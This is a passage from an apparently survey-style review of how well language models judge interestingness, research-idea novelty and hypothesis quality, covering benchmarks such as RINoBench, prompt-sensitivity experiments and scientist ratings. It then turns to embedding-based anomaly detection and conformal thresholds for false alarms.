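| None of the three | 4% ± 6 | 0% | 61% ± 9.5 |
| Classic Go-Explore with visit counts | 4% ± 6 | 0% | 38% ± 22 |

Choosing actions matters most in all three games. This is unsurprising in a game with typed commands, because random commands rarely achieve anything. The effect of the filter is less certain. The first two columns report 25 runs per version, so the drop from 84% to 64% in BabyAI is a drop from 21 successes to 16, and the two intervals overlap. In TextWorld, successes drop from 23 to 16, which is harder to attribute to chance.

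Even if the filter's benefit is real, it may have little to do with interestingness. Without the filter, the archive in BabyAI grew to about eight times the size, and the scaffold pastes the whole archive into the prompt. Some of the loss may come from GPT-4 having to choose from a much longer list, which a program that deleted near-duplicates would also have shortened. The ablation can't separate these explanations because it only compares GPT-4's filter with no filter. The comparison with classic Go-Explore can't either, because that version also chose its actions at random. In BabyAI and TextWorld, it scored the same as the new system with all three roles removed.

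Another TextWorld game, in which the player looks for a coin in a maze of rooms, gives better evidence of the model's judgement. Intelligent Go-Explore found the coin in 88% of runs, while ReAct and Reflexion, two established ways of prompting a model as an agent, never found it. GPT-4 kept picking rooms with unexplored exits and dropped rooms once it had tried all their exits. This was in effect a breadth-first search, which tries all the nearby options before going further, and it almost always found the shortest route. An ordinary program could do the same, but someone would first have to write code to extract the exits from the room descriptions.

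### Inventing tasks as well as judging them

OMNI's Crafter agent chose its tasks from a fixed list. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed the list by having language models write the tasks. The scaffold takes a task from the archive, retrieves similar ones by embedding, and prompts a model for a new task that is interesting and neither too easy nor too hard. A model then writes the simulated world, the reward and a test of success as Python code. If the code doesn't compile, the scaffold sends the error message back to the model, up to five times.

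Before any training, a language model uses a second prompt to compare the new task with the most similar ones in the archive, and rejects it if it isn't interestingly different. A simulated robot trains on the tasks that pass. The archive keeps failed tasks as well as successful ones, so the generator can avoid tasks that are still too hard. For example, after the robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing.

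In one run with training, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the second check rejected only one task. The first prompt's request for interesting tasks may therefore have had more effect than that check. Faldor and colleagues' control removed both at once, so it can't show which mattered.

They compared the full system with this control and with a version that had no archive, using two measures. The first projects the embeddings of all the tasks onto a plane, divides the plane into squares and counts how many squares the tasks fill. The full system filled significantly more, which shows that its tasks were more varied. The second measure counts tasks that the robot learned and that a language model considers interesting compared with earlier ones. The full system also scored higher on this measure, but the result is partly circular because the system had already used a language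 model's judgement to choose its tasks. The generated code that judged whether the robot had succeeded was also imperfect, agreeing with people who watched the robot 72.7% of the time.

### When an embedding is enough

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) also combines embeddings with a judge, and tests how much the judge adds. In this system, language models propose changes to a program, and the scaffold runs and scores each new version. Running a near-copy of an earlier program wastes an evaluation, so the scaffold embeds the new code and calculates its cosine similarity to programs in the same part of the archive. If the highest similarity is above 0.95, the scaffold asks a language model whether the new program is meaningfully different.

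Lange and colleagues tested this on a geometry problem, fitting 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Rejecting everything above the similarity threshold gave substantially better results than using no filter. Adding the language-model judge brought only marginal gains, and the researchers concluded that embedding similarity was already an effective substitute for judging novelty.

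The judge had little room to help because it sees only programs above the threshold. It can keep a valuable change that looks small, such as a different constant in a key formula, but it never sees a program that looks different and does the same thing. The system also doesn't need to judge what is interesting, since it can measure how good a program is by running it. The comparison covers only one problem, but it shows that a builder should try a distance threshold before paying for a model's judgement.

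The same threshold might have worked for OMNI, since "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood" probably have very similar embeddings. Zhang and colleagues' main experiments compared the language model against no filter and against the oracle, so they don't show how well a simple distance threshold would have done.

### Which theorems mathematicians single out

Unlike these experiments, *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) compares a model's verdicts with choices that people made for their own reasons, in this case in mathematics. It uses Mathlib, a library of theorems with computer-checked proofs, and three signs that people had singled out a theorem: contributors had marked it as a main result of its file, curators had put it on a list such as "100 theorems", or the documentation called it by a name, such as Fermat's little theorem.

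Gangloff used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, as the judge. He prompted it to rate how significant working mathematicians would consider each theorem, from 0 for a routine lemma to 9 for a famous landmark, and used the probability-weighted average score. He hid the theorems' names so that the judge couldn't recognise them by name.

The alternative was a profile of 15 features that a program can compute once the theorem is proved. They include the length of the statement, the length of the proof relative to the statement, the length of the chain of earlier results the theorem depends on, and the number of areas of mathematics the proof draws on. Some features come from language models, such as how surprising the statement's wording is and how far its embedding lies from those of earlier results. A logistic regression learned each feature's weight from the human choices, while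 the judge had no such training.

The table shows AUROCs, which Gangloff calculated within each area of mathematics and then averaged.

| Predictor | Marked as main result | On a curated list | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Length of the chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Judge shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
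| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

No single feature does as well as the whole profile, which fits the fact that past formulas each captured one aspect of interest. The judge does slightly worse than the profile, but it wasn't given the proofs. When Gangloff gave it the proofs as well, on a subset of about 24,000 theorems, it tied with the profile on main results and named theorems and beat it on curated lists, by 0.820 to 0.775. Combining the two still gave the best score on all three.

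The judge's lead on the lists suggests that it had information the features lacked. Gangloff concludes that this information is the canon, meaning the results that mathematicians teach, survey and treat as landmarks. No measurement of a proof can supply this, because it is a fact about mathematicians. If the judge had instead been recognising famous statements without their names, it should have led on named theorems, which are well known almost by definition, and its lead should have been larger on lists of landmarks than on an undergraduate syllabus. Gangloff found neither pattern. His explanation fits the results well, but he inferred it from the pattern of scores and didn't test it directly.

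The features depend on having formal proofs to measure. Gangloff repeated the comparison on ordinary research papers, where the task was to predict which results the authors stated in their introductions. The judge scored 0.669, compared with 0.626 for features of the proof and 0.529 for features of the statement. It did slightly better on 1,418 papers that appeared after the model's release, so its advantage didn't come from remembering the papers. The practical advantage of a general model is that it can work from ordinary text when nobody has extracted the structure that a formula needs.

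The judge was much weaker on close variants. Gangloff had a language model write dull versions of 1,467 theorems, such as special cases and weaker statements. With the trivial variants removed, the judge ranked the real theorem first in 45% of groups, where guessing would give 26%. The features scored 62%, but much of that came from the text just before each theorem, which the theorem's author had written to lead up to it. Without that text, they were only modestly better than chance. An exploring agent constantly has to choose between close variants like these, and OMNI's numerical repeats were an unusually easy case. The judge also did little better than guessing at identifying which definitions mathematicians consider important (AUROC 0.549).

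Theorems can be singled out for reasons other than being interesting. Teachers may include a theorem because it is easy to prove in class, and a well-known author's results get more attention. A stronger model might also do better than one from 2024, though Llama-3.1-70B, a larger judge from another family, ranked the theorems in much the same order.

### Have models absorbed human notions of interest?

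OMNI is based on the claim that models have learned human notions of interestingness from their training data. Gangloff's results partly support this, since a general model with no special training can predict fairly well what a community has singled out, partly because it has learned what that community already values. This helps with ranking theorems that resemble known ones, but less with discoveries that nobody has an opinion on yet.

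Results are similar for ratings of mathematics problems. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models and 63 people with some college mathematics to rate competition problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty. For average interest ratings, the squared correlation between models and people ranged from 0.48 to 0.78, where 1 would be perfect. It was 0.72 between two halves of the human group, so the best models predicted the average about as well as other people did. However, the study used only 18 problems, and one of them, "What is 28 + 13?", is easy to recognise as dull.

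The models matched people less well when the comparison went beyond average ratings. Within one person's ratings, interest and difficulty had an average squared correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.9 or higher for the reasoning models. A builder who asks such a model for interesting problems may therefore mostly get hard ones. The models' ratings also failed to reproduce the range of human opinion. The average gap between the model and human distributions was 21.2 points for GPT-5, compared with 9.5 between two halves of the human group. Mistral 7B Instruct, a small and much less capable model, came closest at 12.4. Pooling ratings from several models reduced the gap to about the human level, so using a single model to judge interest misses some of the variety in human opinion.

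Rating a list of problems is also different from choosing what to do. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of choice with an alchemy game. On each of 144 turns, the player picks one of six potions and tries to find its recipe, which has two or four ingredients. The researchers don't tell players which potion to make or that they will later be tested on all six. They compared 175 people with 50 runs of each of five models.

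People gradually worked out the recipes for different potions, then tended to rehearse them in rotation. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the game but did worse on the surprise test, because they had kept making potions they already knew. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to human behaviour, though its runs varied less than people's. Telling models to reason step by step or to act as a human participant changed little for most of them. The game is artificial, and choosing a potion differs from answering OMNI's explicit question about which skills are interestingly different. Still, the results suggest that a builder shouldn't expect human-like curiosity from a model without building it into the prompt or scaffold.

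Agents that invent their own tasks also tend to repeat themselves. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let an agent built on a small model, Qwen3-4B, set its own programming tasks. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a prime number checker and several programs for spotting perfect squares, which are all common exercises in training data. It also repeated tasks that it had not recorded in its memory file. Recording the task, the action and the outcome together gave the most varied results. For an agent like this, novelty depends as much on the scaffold supplying the right history as on the model's judgement.

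Even with a complete history, a model may still fail to find new states. In *Cultural Alien Sampler*, Artiles, Yakura and colleagues had GPT-4o propose concepts for a series of artworks and gave it a novelty score for each result. Over 200 rounds, it soon stopped exploring new areas. When it could choose any concept, 95% of its steps landed close to earlier ones, and on average 74% of its concepts also appeared in its other runs. Restricting it to a list of 3,500 concepts reduced this repetition to 59%, probably because the list showed it less familiar options. A builder can apply the same idea by having a program draw unusual candidates at random and asking the model only to choose among them.

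Herrmann and Schmidhuber raise a deeper objection. Even if a model had absorbed human interests perfectly, OMNI would in effect favour tasks that a human would want to learn next, and a machine with different abilities and knowledge may gain more from other tasks. A language model also has no special knowledge of what the agent it guides, or even the model itself, will soon be able to learn. OMNI partly addresses this objection by measuring the agent's learning progress and using the model only to discard tasks. The model's judgments still come from human experience, though, and that experience may offer little help in the unexplored areas where an agent would most need guidance.

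## Judging whether a research idea is new

Automated research systems have to decide which of their own ideas are worth pursuing. In one such system, The AI Scientist, language models propose machine learning ideas, run experiments and write papers about the results. The system first checks whether each idea is new, to avoid repeating published experiments.

To check whether an idea is new, the scaffold gives it to a language model, which writes a search query for Semantic Scholar, an online index of research papers. The scaffold runs the query and adds the results to the next prompt. The model then either searches again or judges the idea "novel" or "not novel". *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026), which tested this checker among others, reports a default limit of ten rounds of searching.

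*InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter check. Its prompt requires the agent to search with at least three differently worded queries and read the relevant papers. If an idea's core contribution already exists, the agent must revise or replace the idea. It must also record any overlap it can't rule out.

Judging whether a research idea is new is harder than comparing a state with an archive. An exploring agent's scaffold records every state, so the archive has no gaps, but a novelty checker can compare an idea with only the few papers its searches return. Suppose a system proposes using a phone's microphone to detect worn bicycle brake pads. A search for bicycles, brakes and phones might find nothing, even if railway engineers had used the same method for years under the name "acoustic monitoring".

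Even if the model found the railway paper, it would still have to decide whether applying a known method from trains to bicycles counts as a new idea. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, follow earlier researchers in accepting that new combinations of known elements, and new uses for them, can be novel. But nearly every idea combines known elements, so someone has to judge whether the combination is different enough from earlier work, and experts often can't explain how they make that judgment.

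### Good reasons, poor scores

Schopf and Färber built RINoBench to measure how well models judge whether a research idea is new. It contains 1,381 research ideas with novelty scores based on expert reviews. The ideas come from papers submitted in 2022 and 2023 to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. About three reviewers scored each paper for the novelty and significance of its technical and empirical contributions. Schopf and Färber kept only papers whose scores differed by at most one point, averaged the scores and sorted the averages into five categories.

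A language model condensed each paper into a problem, an objective and a proposed solution. The judge receives this summary, the rubric and the abstracts of related papers cited in the original paper, about 25 on average. It doesn't have to search for related work, so the test measures only how well it judges novelty once that work has been found.

The table shows a summary of the rubric, the number of test ideas in each category, and GPT-5's F1 scores. The random column shows the average score a program would get by picking each category equally often.

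| Score | Meaning | Test ideas | F1, random answers | F1, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything already exists in earlier work | 15 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| 2 | A minor variation on existing work | 60 | 20.8 | 16.7 |
| 3 | Known parts in a new combination or setting | 87 | 24.4 | 32.2 |
| 4 | Introduces aspects not found in earlier work | 81 | 23.8 | 37.3 |
| 5 | Highly innovative, may open new directions | 34 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
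| Average (macro-F1) | | 277 | 18.5 | 17.2 |

GPT-5 had the best average of the seven models tested, but it was slightly below random. None of the seven correctly identified any idea in category 1, the lowest. They mostly answered 3 or 4, and Schopf and Färber conclude that models look for some novelty in an idea even when there is none. This is a serious weakness in a filter, which is supposed to catch the ideas in category 1.

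The models were typically wrong by about one category. GPT-5 was wrong by 0.93 of a category on average, which is worse than the 0.86 that a program would get by answering 3 every time.

The models' written reasons looked much better than their scores. GPT-5's justifications contained about 90% of the experts' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new, and fewer than 1% of its arguments lacked support in the material. Schopf and Färber describe this as a gap between sound reasoning and poor verdicts. But GPT-5 may have covered so many of the experts' points because it made so many points overall. For every point the experts made about known work, it added about 1.2 others that they hadn't made. A long enough list will include most of what an expert would mention, without showing which point decides whether the idea is new. The benchmark also relied on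 another model, GPT-4.1, to match the arguments.

The reference scores also have faults. Reviewers rated novelty and significance together, so a new but unimportant idea could get a low score, and the boundary between a 3 and a 4 depends on how the averages were rounded. These faults could explain some confusion between neighbouring categories, but not why every model missed all 15 of the lowest-rated ideas.

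Newer models show the same pattern. In *Think-Probe-Respond*, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) ran the test on six more models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, and the best macro-F1 was 17.1. They suspected that the models contained better information about novelty than appeared in their answers, so they looked for it in the hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes on the way to each token.

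The method has three steps. The model first reasons about the idea using verbal descriptions of the categories, without numbers it could anchor on. A small classifier, trained on labelled ideas, then predicts the category from the hidden state at the last token of the reasoning. Finally, the scaffold inserts the description of that category into the text, and the model continues with its justification.

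On nine open models, this gave macro-F1 scores of 20.0 to 25.2, an average improvement of 22% over the best alternative for each model. Most of the models now identified some ideas in the lowest category. This is real progress, but the best score is still not far above the 18.5 of random answers. It is also unclear how much the reasoning contributed. When Schopf and colleagues applied classifiers to the hidden state at the first token of the reasoning, the nine models averaged 20.0, compared with 22.3 at the end. The method also needs access to hidden states, which providers of closed models don't give.

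### The same judge with a different prompt

RINoBench uses one prompt per model. Sternlicht and colleagues examined how much a model's verdict depends on the prompt and on other choices that builders seldom test.

The sample came from papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and their reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted every passage in which a reviewer affirmed or disputed the contribution's originality. A doctoral student checked 50 of these passages and agreed with the model's reading of 47. A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and it was accepted with ratings in the top tenth of its research area. 154 papers met these criteria. Another 145 had the opposite pattern of comments and were rejected with ratings in the bottom tenth.

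The researchers also wanted to test judges on machine-written ideas, since novelty checks are normally applied to such ideas. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the name of a research area and asked for a novel idea, with no literature search and no second attempt. They repeated this until each of the 154 novel papers had a machine-written counterpart from the same area.

The six judges were three Claude models and three GPT-5 models, all trained on data from before the papers' submission deadline. They received only abstracts, with experimental results removed. In the pointwise format, a judge decided whether one idea was novel enough for a top conference, and the scaffold took the majority of three calls. In the pairwise format, the judge chose the more novel of two ideas, three times in each order, and an even split counted as a tie.

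The standard prompt told the judge to act as a senior reviewer, defined novelty and warned against giving credit for merely combining common methods. Two of the alternatives were much shorter. The first told the judge that reviewers for a top AI conference had judged one of the ideas novel and the other not, and asked it to identify the novel one. The second was nearly identical but left out the sentence about reviewers and just asked which idea was novel.

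Leaving out the reviewers lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points on pairs of a novel paper and a machine-written idea, where guessing would give 50%. That drop is calculated with ties counted as wrong, and it is slightly smaller in the table, which counts them as half right.

| Judge | Standard prompt | "Which did reviewers judge novel?" | "Which is novel?" | Standard prompt with five related abstracts |
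|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.1% | 66.2% | 44.5% | 67.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.1% | 95.5% | 77.0% | 82.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 100.0% | 86.0% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 66.6% | 82.5% | 60.1% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.3% | 84.4% | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.5% | 94.8% | 45.8% | 76.3% |

These accuracies depend on the labels being right, but the unreliability doesn't. If two prompts give different verdicts on the same pair, at least one verdict is wrong, whichever idea is really more novel. So if the verdicts differ on a share d of the pairs, then

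average accuracy of the two prompts ≤ 1 − d/2.

GPT-5.4's verdicts under the two prompts differed on 55.8% of the pairs. At most one of two differing verdicts can be right, so the prompts' average accuracy can't exceed 72.1%, whatever the correct labels are. Builders can compare verdicts this way on their own system's ideas without asking an expert. The comparison can expose an unreliable judge, but it can't show that a judge is accurate, since the judge could give the same wrong verdicts under both prompts.

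The two prompts arguably pose different questions. The first calls for a prediction about reviewers, which a judge could make by spotting which abstract reads like a real conference paper. Claude Opus 4.6 may have got every pair right this way, because the other abstract was always machine-written. Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote all the ideas in one format to remove differences of style, and the swings grew larger, but the content could still reveal which idea came from a real paper.

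A third prompt provides better evidence against the objection. It also mentioned the reviewers, but said they had judged one idea "more novel" than the other. GPT-5.4 scored 62.7% with this wording and 94.8% when the prompt said that one idea was novel and the other was not. Both prompts called for a prediction about reviewers, so a difference in the question can hardly explain the 32-point gap.

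Judges were steadier when people had written both ideas. All six scored between 80% and 87% with the standard prompt, and leaving out the reviewers lowered GPT-5.4's score by only about 7 points. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 21 points, but nearly all of that drop came from extra ties rather than reversed choices. A builder who validated these two judges on human papers would therefore have picked GPT-5.4 as the steadier one, even though its score collapsed on machine-written ideas.

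Even the scores on human papers probably overstate how well the judges assess novelty. The novel papers came from the top tenth by overall rating and the others from the bottom tenth, so a judge could score well just by recognising good work in general.

The labels for the machine-written ideas are weaker because nobody reviewed those ideas. The researchers assumed that each one was less novel than any of the 154 papers. To check this, a computer science professor judged 30 pairs, including 25 that Claude Opus 4.6 had got wrong, without knowing which idea came from the human paper. The professor judged the human paper more novel every time. This makes widespread labeling errors unlikely, but it is one person's opinion of 30 pairs, and the assumption becomes less reliable as the models that generate ideas improve.

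### Why the usual remedies helped little

Lowering the judges' reasoning effort from high to low usually made no clear difference, even though comparing an idea with everything the model has read seems to require more reasoning. Scores fell by at most 7 points, and some judges did better with less reasoning.

Retrieving five related abstracts improved two of the Claude judges by more than 10 points each but had no reliable effect on the rest. Sternlicht and colleagues read ten cases in which retrieval had turned a correct pointwise verdict into a wrong one. In one, the judge had rightly called a combination of two concepts novel, but after seeing one paper on each concept, it called the idea "a direct combination of existing ingredients". In another, the judge had correctly described an idea as a collection of known parts, but then called it novel because the retrieved papers didn't contain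 it. The second error is the most serious for a novelty check, because a search that misses relevant papers can make any idea look new.

Better search didn't solve the problem. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than any of the six, unlimited web searches. Its macro-F1 on the mixed set was 0.78, 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with five abstracts, and it cost ten times as much. The experiment's date cutoff may have made retrieval somewhat less effective. To keep the submitted papers out of the results, the researchers excluded everything published after March 2025, about six months before the deadline, but the reviewers could have had more recent work in mind.

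Purpose-built novelty checkers did even worse than prompted judges. Sternlicht and colleagues tested two of them, The AI Scientist's search loop and a checker that retrieves, filters and ranks papers, using the same models as their prompted judges. The cheapest prompted judge beat both by 8 to 29 points of macro-F1 and cost up to 32 times less. So the check that The AI Scientist uses to screen ideas for its experiments seems to be less accurate than asking the same model one plain question.

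Removing the warnings from the standard prompt made every judge 5 to 13 points worse at comparing papers with machine-written ideas, but made little difference on human pairs. This is probably because machine-written ideas often string common methods together, and judges give them credit for it unless the prompt forbids this.

Sternlicht and colleagues used language models as judges to compare ideas from a stronger and a weaker model of the same family. Changing only the judges' prompt reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average, and moved the share of pairs won by the stronger model by up to 29 percentage points. This is another reason for caution when reading papers about idea-generating systems, since a system's reported lead in novelty may be smaller than that shift.

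### Scientists rate hypotheses about their own problems

Reviews of machine learning papers are a narrow basis for conclusions about science. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, collected ratings from other fields. They invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, to judge machine-written hypotheses about the puzzles in their own papers. Twenty-six models wrote the hypotheses from descriptions of the puzzles that left out the scientists' answers. Each scientist saw five hypotheses and rated their novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and how willing they would be to pursue them. The study received 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

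Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web, then rated the hypotheses using the same rubric. None of the models' ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality. The models' ratings bunched in the upper middle of the nine-point scale, while the scientists rated weak ideas harshly. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores widened the spread by only 0.33 points. These results repeat the pattern that RINoBench revealed, with other models and in other sciences.

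The judges also scored machine-written hypotheses as more novel than human-written ones (7.30 to 6.20 for DeepSeek R1, and 6.67 to 4.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash). This looks like bias, and is consistent with GPT-5.4's tendency to choose machine-written ideas over leading conference papers. But the survey can't prove it, because the scientists rated only machine-written hypotheses.

Some of the disagreement may arise because the scientists gave lower novelty ratings to hypotheses that resembled their own. An idea could lose points because it wasn't new to the scientist rating it. This is Boden's psychological sense of "new", which a model given only the puzzle can't assess. The three models used as judges are also old by the standards of late 2026.

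Bao and colleagues got better results by training a model on the ratings. They converted the ratings into pairs, each recording which of two hypotheses a scientist preferred, and trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, to give every hypothesis a score s. The training assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A)),

so equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the model until the preferred hypotheses tend to score higher, and it asks for a wider gap where the scientist's two ratings were further apart.

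The biology version picked the more novel hypothesis in 69% of new pairs, and the social science version did so in 64%. Prompted models that compared two hypotheses directly were right 53% to 61% of the time, and rephrasing the question without changing its meaning shifted their choices. As with hate speech, examples seem to convey a community's standard better than a short description does.

Bao and colleagues point out that their model also exceeded the 61% agreement between human reviewers. The comparison is loose because the 61% comes from reviewers of complete papers at 46 conferences, while the model predicted one scientist's preferences among hypotheses about a single puzzle. The trained model also reproduces the taste of the scientists who supplied the ratings, and it will need new ratings as their fields change.

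### A judge that matched the experts

Liu and colleagues found much closer agreement. On 72 ideas, a strong judge correlated with experts at 0.59, while the experts correlated with one another at 0.57. Taken at face value, these figures mean the judge was as good as another expert.

The sample has only 72 ideas, so the 95% range around the correlation of 0.59 is wide, from about 0.41 to 0.72. The judge could be clearly worse than an expert or clearly better. Even the bottom of the range is above 0.35, though, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference from the survey.

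Matching the experts is also a modest standard when they agree so little. If each expert's score is a shared opinion plus independent noise, a judge whose scores matched the shared opinion exactly would correlate with a single expert at √0.57, or about 0.75.

Liu and colleagues used two models as judges throughout their evaluation, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and the two don't always agree. They rated ideas from 11 research systems, including the team's own two InsightPro workflows and nine systems built by other groups. When all the systems ran on the small model Qwen3.8-27B, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked the InsightPro workflows first and second for novelty, while GPT-6 Astra ranked three other systems above both.

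Results on a related task suggest the opposite. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Other researchers would agree with these labels an estimated 77% of the time, compared with 53% for the scores before discussion.

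The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way. Baig and colleagues found that every other leading model scored within two standard deviations of chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the strongest models on general tests of agents. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither the researchers nor the models could form a considered opinion, because the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and the models had few tokens and no web search.

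### Can the results be reconciled?

| Study | What the judges did | Prompted judges | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schopf and Färber | Sorted 277 ideas into five categories | Macro-F1 of 17.2 at best | Not measured |
| Sternlicht and colleagues | Chose between a paper and a machine-written idea, 154 pairs | 45.8% to 94.8% for GPT-5.4, depending on the prompt | One professor agreed with 30 of 30 labels |
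| Bao and colleagues | Rated hypotheses about scientists' own puzzles | Correlation of 0.35 at best | Not measured on the same hypotheses |
| Liu and colleagues | Rated 72 ideas | Correlation of 0.59 | Correlation of 0.57 |
| Baig and colleagues | Chose the better of two proposals, 92 pairs | 60% at best | 77% |

Only weak evidence supports the simplest explanation for the good result, which is that the models are better. GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5 on RINoBench. GPT-5.6 Sol with unlimited searches did worse than an older Claude model with five abstracts, and it scored near chance on TASTE. However, the two judges in InsightPro's main evaluation, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, are later models, so a recent improvement could still explain the result.

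The choice of measure explains part of the conflict. A correlation depends only on whether scores rise and fall together, so a judge can stay in the middle of the scale and still get a high one. Suppose experts give five ideas the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge gives them 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4. The correlation is high, at 0.87, but the judge gets three of the five scores wrong and gives a 3 to an idea that isn't new at all. The same judge could do well in the InsightPro comparison and very badly on RINoBench.

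How much the items differ probably matters even more, because any judge does better when good and bad items are far apart. Sternlicht's judges did reasonably well on papers from opposite ends of the ratings. Claude Fable 5 scored 69% on TASTE pairs whose proposals answered different questions, well above its overall 60%. InsightPro's full evaluation includes ideas from weak and strong models, whose average scores ranged from 2.63 to 3.28, and that much variety would raise the correlation. By contrast, each scientist in the survey rated five hypotheses about one puzzle. Gangloff's theorem judge also struggled with close variants, though it could pick out landmarks.

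The tasks also differ. TASTE compares proposals on overall quality, and a novel proposal can be a bad one, so TASTE's results alone are weak evidence about novelty.

Differences between items and measures can explain most of the gap between 0.35 and 0.59, but not why one sentence in the prompt changes half of a judge's verdicts. InsightPro's correlation doesn't resolve this, because a judge can agree with experts under one prompt and not under another. The missing experiment would give the same judge several reasonable prompts and have several experts rate the same machine-written ideas, including many close variants.

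Until someone tests whether a single novelty verdict is reliable, a builder shouldn't use one to discard ideas or certify them as new. The reasons behind a verdict are probably more useful. Models were good at listing what an idea shares with the papers they were given, and they rarely invented an overlap. A system can therefore give a researcher the closest papers and the list of overlaps, and the researcher can decide whether the rest of the idea is new enough to be worth an experiment.

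## Detecting anomalies in machines, records and data streams

Operators of water pumps, data centres and driverless cars want to detect anomalies, which are departures from normal operation. An outlier is a value far from most others in a data set, and it may be harmless, as when a healthy pump runs hot on the warmest day of the year. An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data that a particular model learned from. For a vision system trained only on daylight photographs, an ordinary street at night is out of distribution.

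### Distance from stored normal examples

One common statistical detector stores examples of normal operation and measures how far each new input lies from the closest ones. *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues, 2026) classes such methods as distance-based, as distinct from density-based methods, which look for isolated points, and prediction-based methods, which forecast the next reading and treat a large error as a sign of an anomaly.

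The score can be the average distance from a new item to the k nearest items in the normal data. This is the novelty formula for exploring agents, with normal data in place of the archive. For a pump, the program might compare each new temperature and vibration reading with stored normal readings, and the score would rise as a failing bearing moved the new readings away from the stored ones.

For text and images, the program can compare embeddings. The simplest score that Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, describe is

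score(x) = −max cos(e(x), eᵢ),

where e(x) is the embedding of the new input and the maximum runs over the stored embeddings eᵢ. The score rises as the best match gets worse.

### A threshold that limits false alarms

The program still needs a cut-off score above which it raises an alarm. Suppose the pump's operator scores 99 normal runs that aren't among the stored examples and sets the cut-off at the 95th-lowest score. If the next run is also normal and comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only the top five places trigger an alarm, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

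In general, with n normal runs and a permitted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

and the brackets mean rounding up. This is a form of conformal prediction. It works with any score, including a bad one, and it doesn't limit misses. A detector that raised alarms at random on 5% of runs would meet the same limit.

The argument assumes that past and future normal runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. This assumption can fail when conditions change, so a threshold set in winter may not work in summer. Sinha and colleagues tested a detector based on image embeddings with a simulated car. It wrongly flagged 5% of normal observations when its stored examples came from the same routes as the test, but 57% when they came from other routes, because the embeddings also reflected unfamiliar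 scenery.

Even if the assumption holds, the 5% is an average over possible sets of 99 runs. The rate for one particular set could easily be anywhere from 2% to 10%.

The limit also applies only to the unit that the operator scored. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tests a monitor that uses a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) and counts a robot's whole run as a failure if the model flags any moment in it. If each of 100 moments had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 63% of normal runs would trigger at least one. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring moments resemble each other. The operator can avoid the problem by giving each run a single score, such as the highest score of any moment in it, before setting the threshold.

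### Most alarms are false when faults are rare

A 5% false-alarm rate sounds low, but its effect depends on how common faults are. If p is the share of cases with a fault, then

precision = TPR · p / (TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p)),

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Suppose one case in 1,000 has a fault, and the detector has a 95% true-positive rate and a 5% false-positive rate. In 100,000 cases, it finds 95 of the 100 faults and wrongly flags 4,995 of the 99,900 normal cases. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms are real, or about 2%.

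Finding every fault would hardly change the precision. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%, but the ranking method needs at least 999 normal runs to set a limit that low.

Test results can hide the problem because test sets usually contain a much higher share of anomalies than real data. A detector with 97% precision on a test set that is half anomalies may be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm in real use.

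### Familiar objects in an abnormal situation

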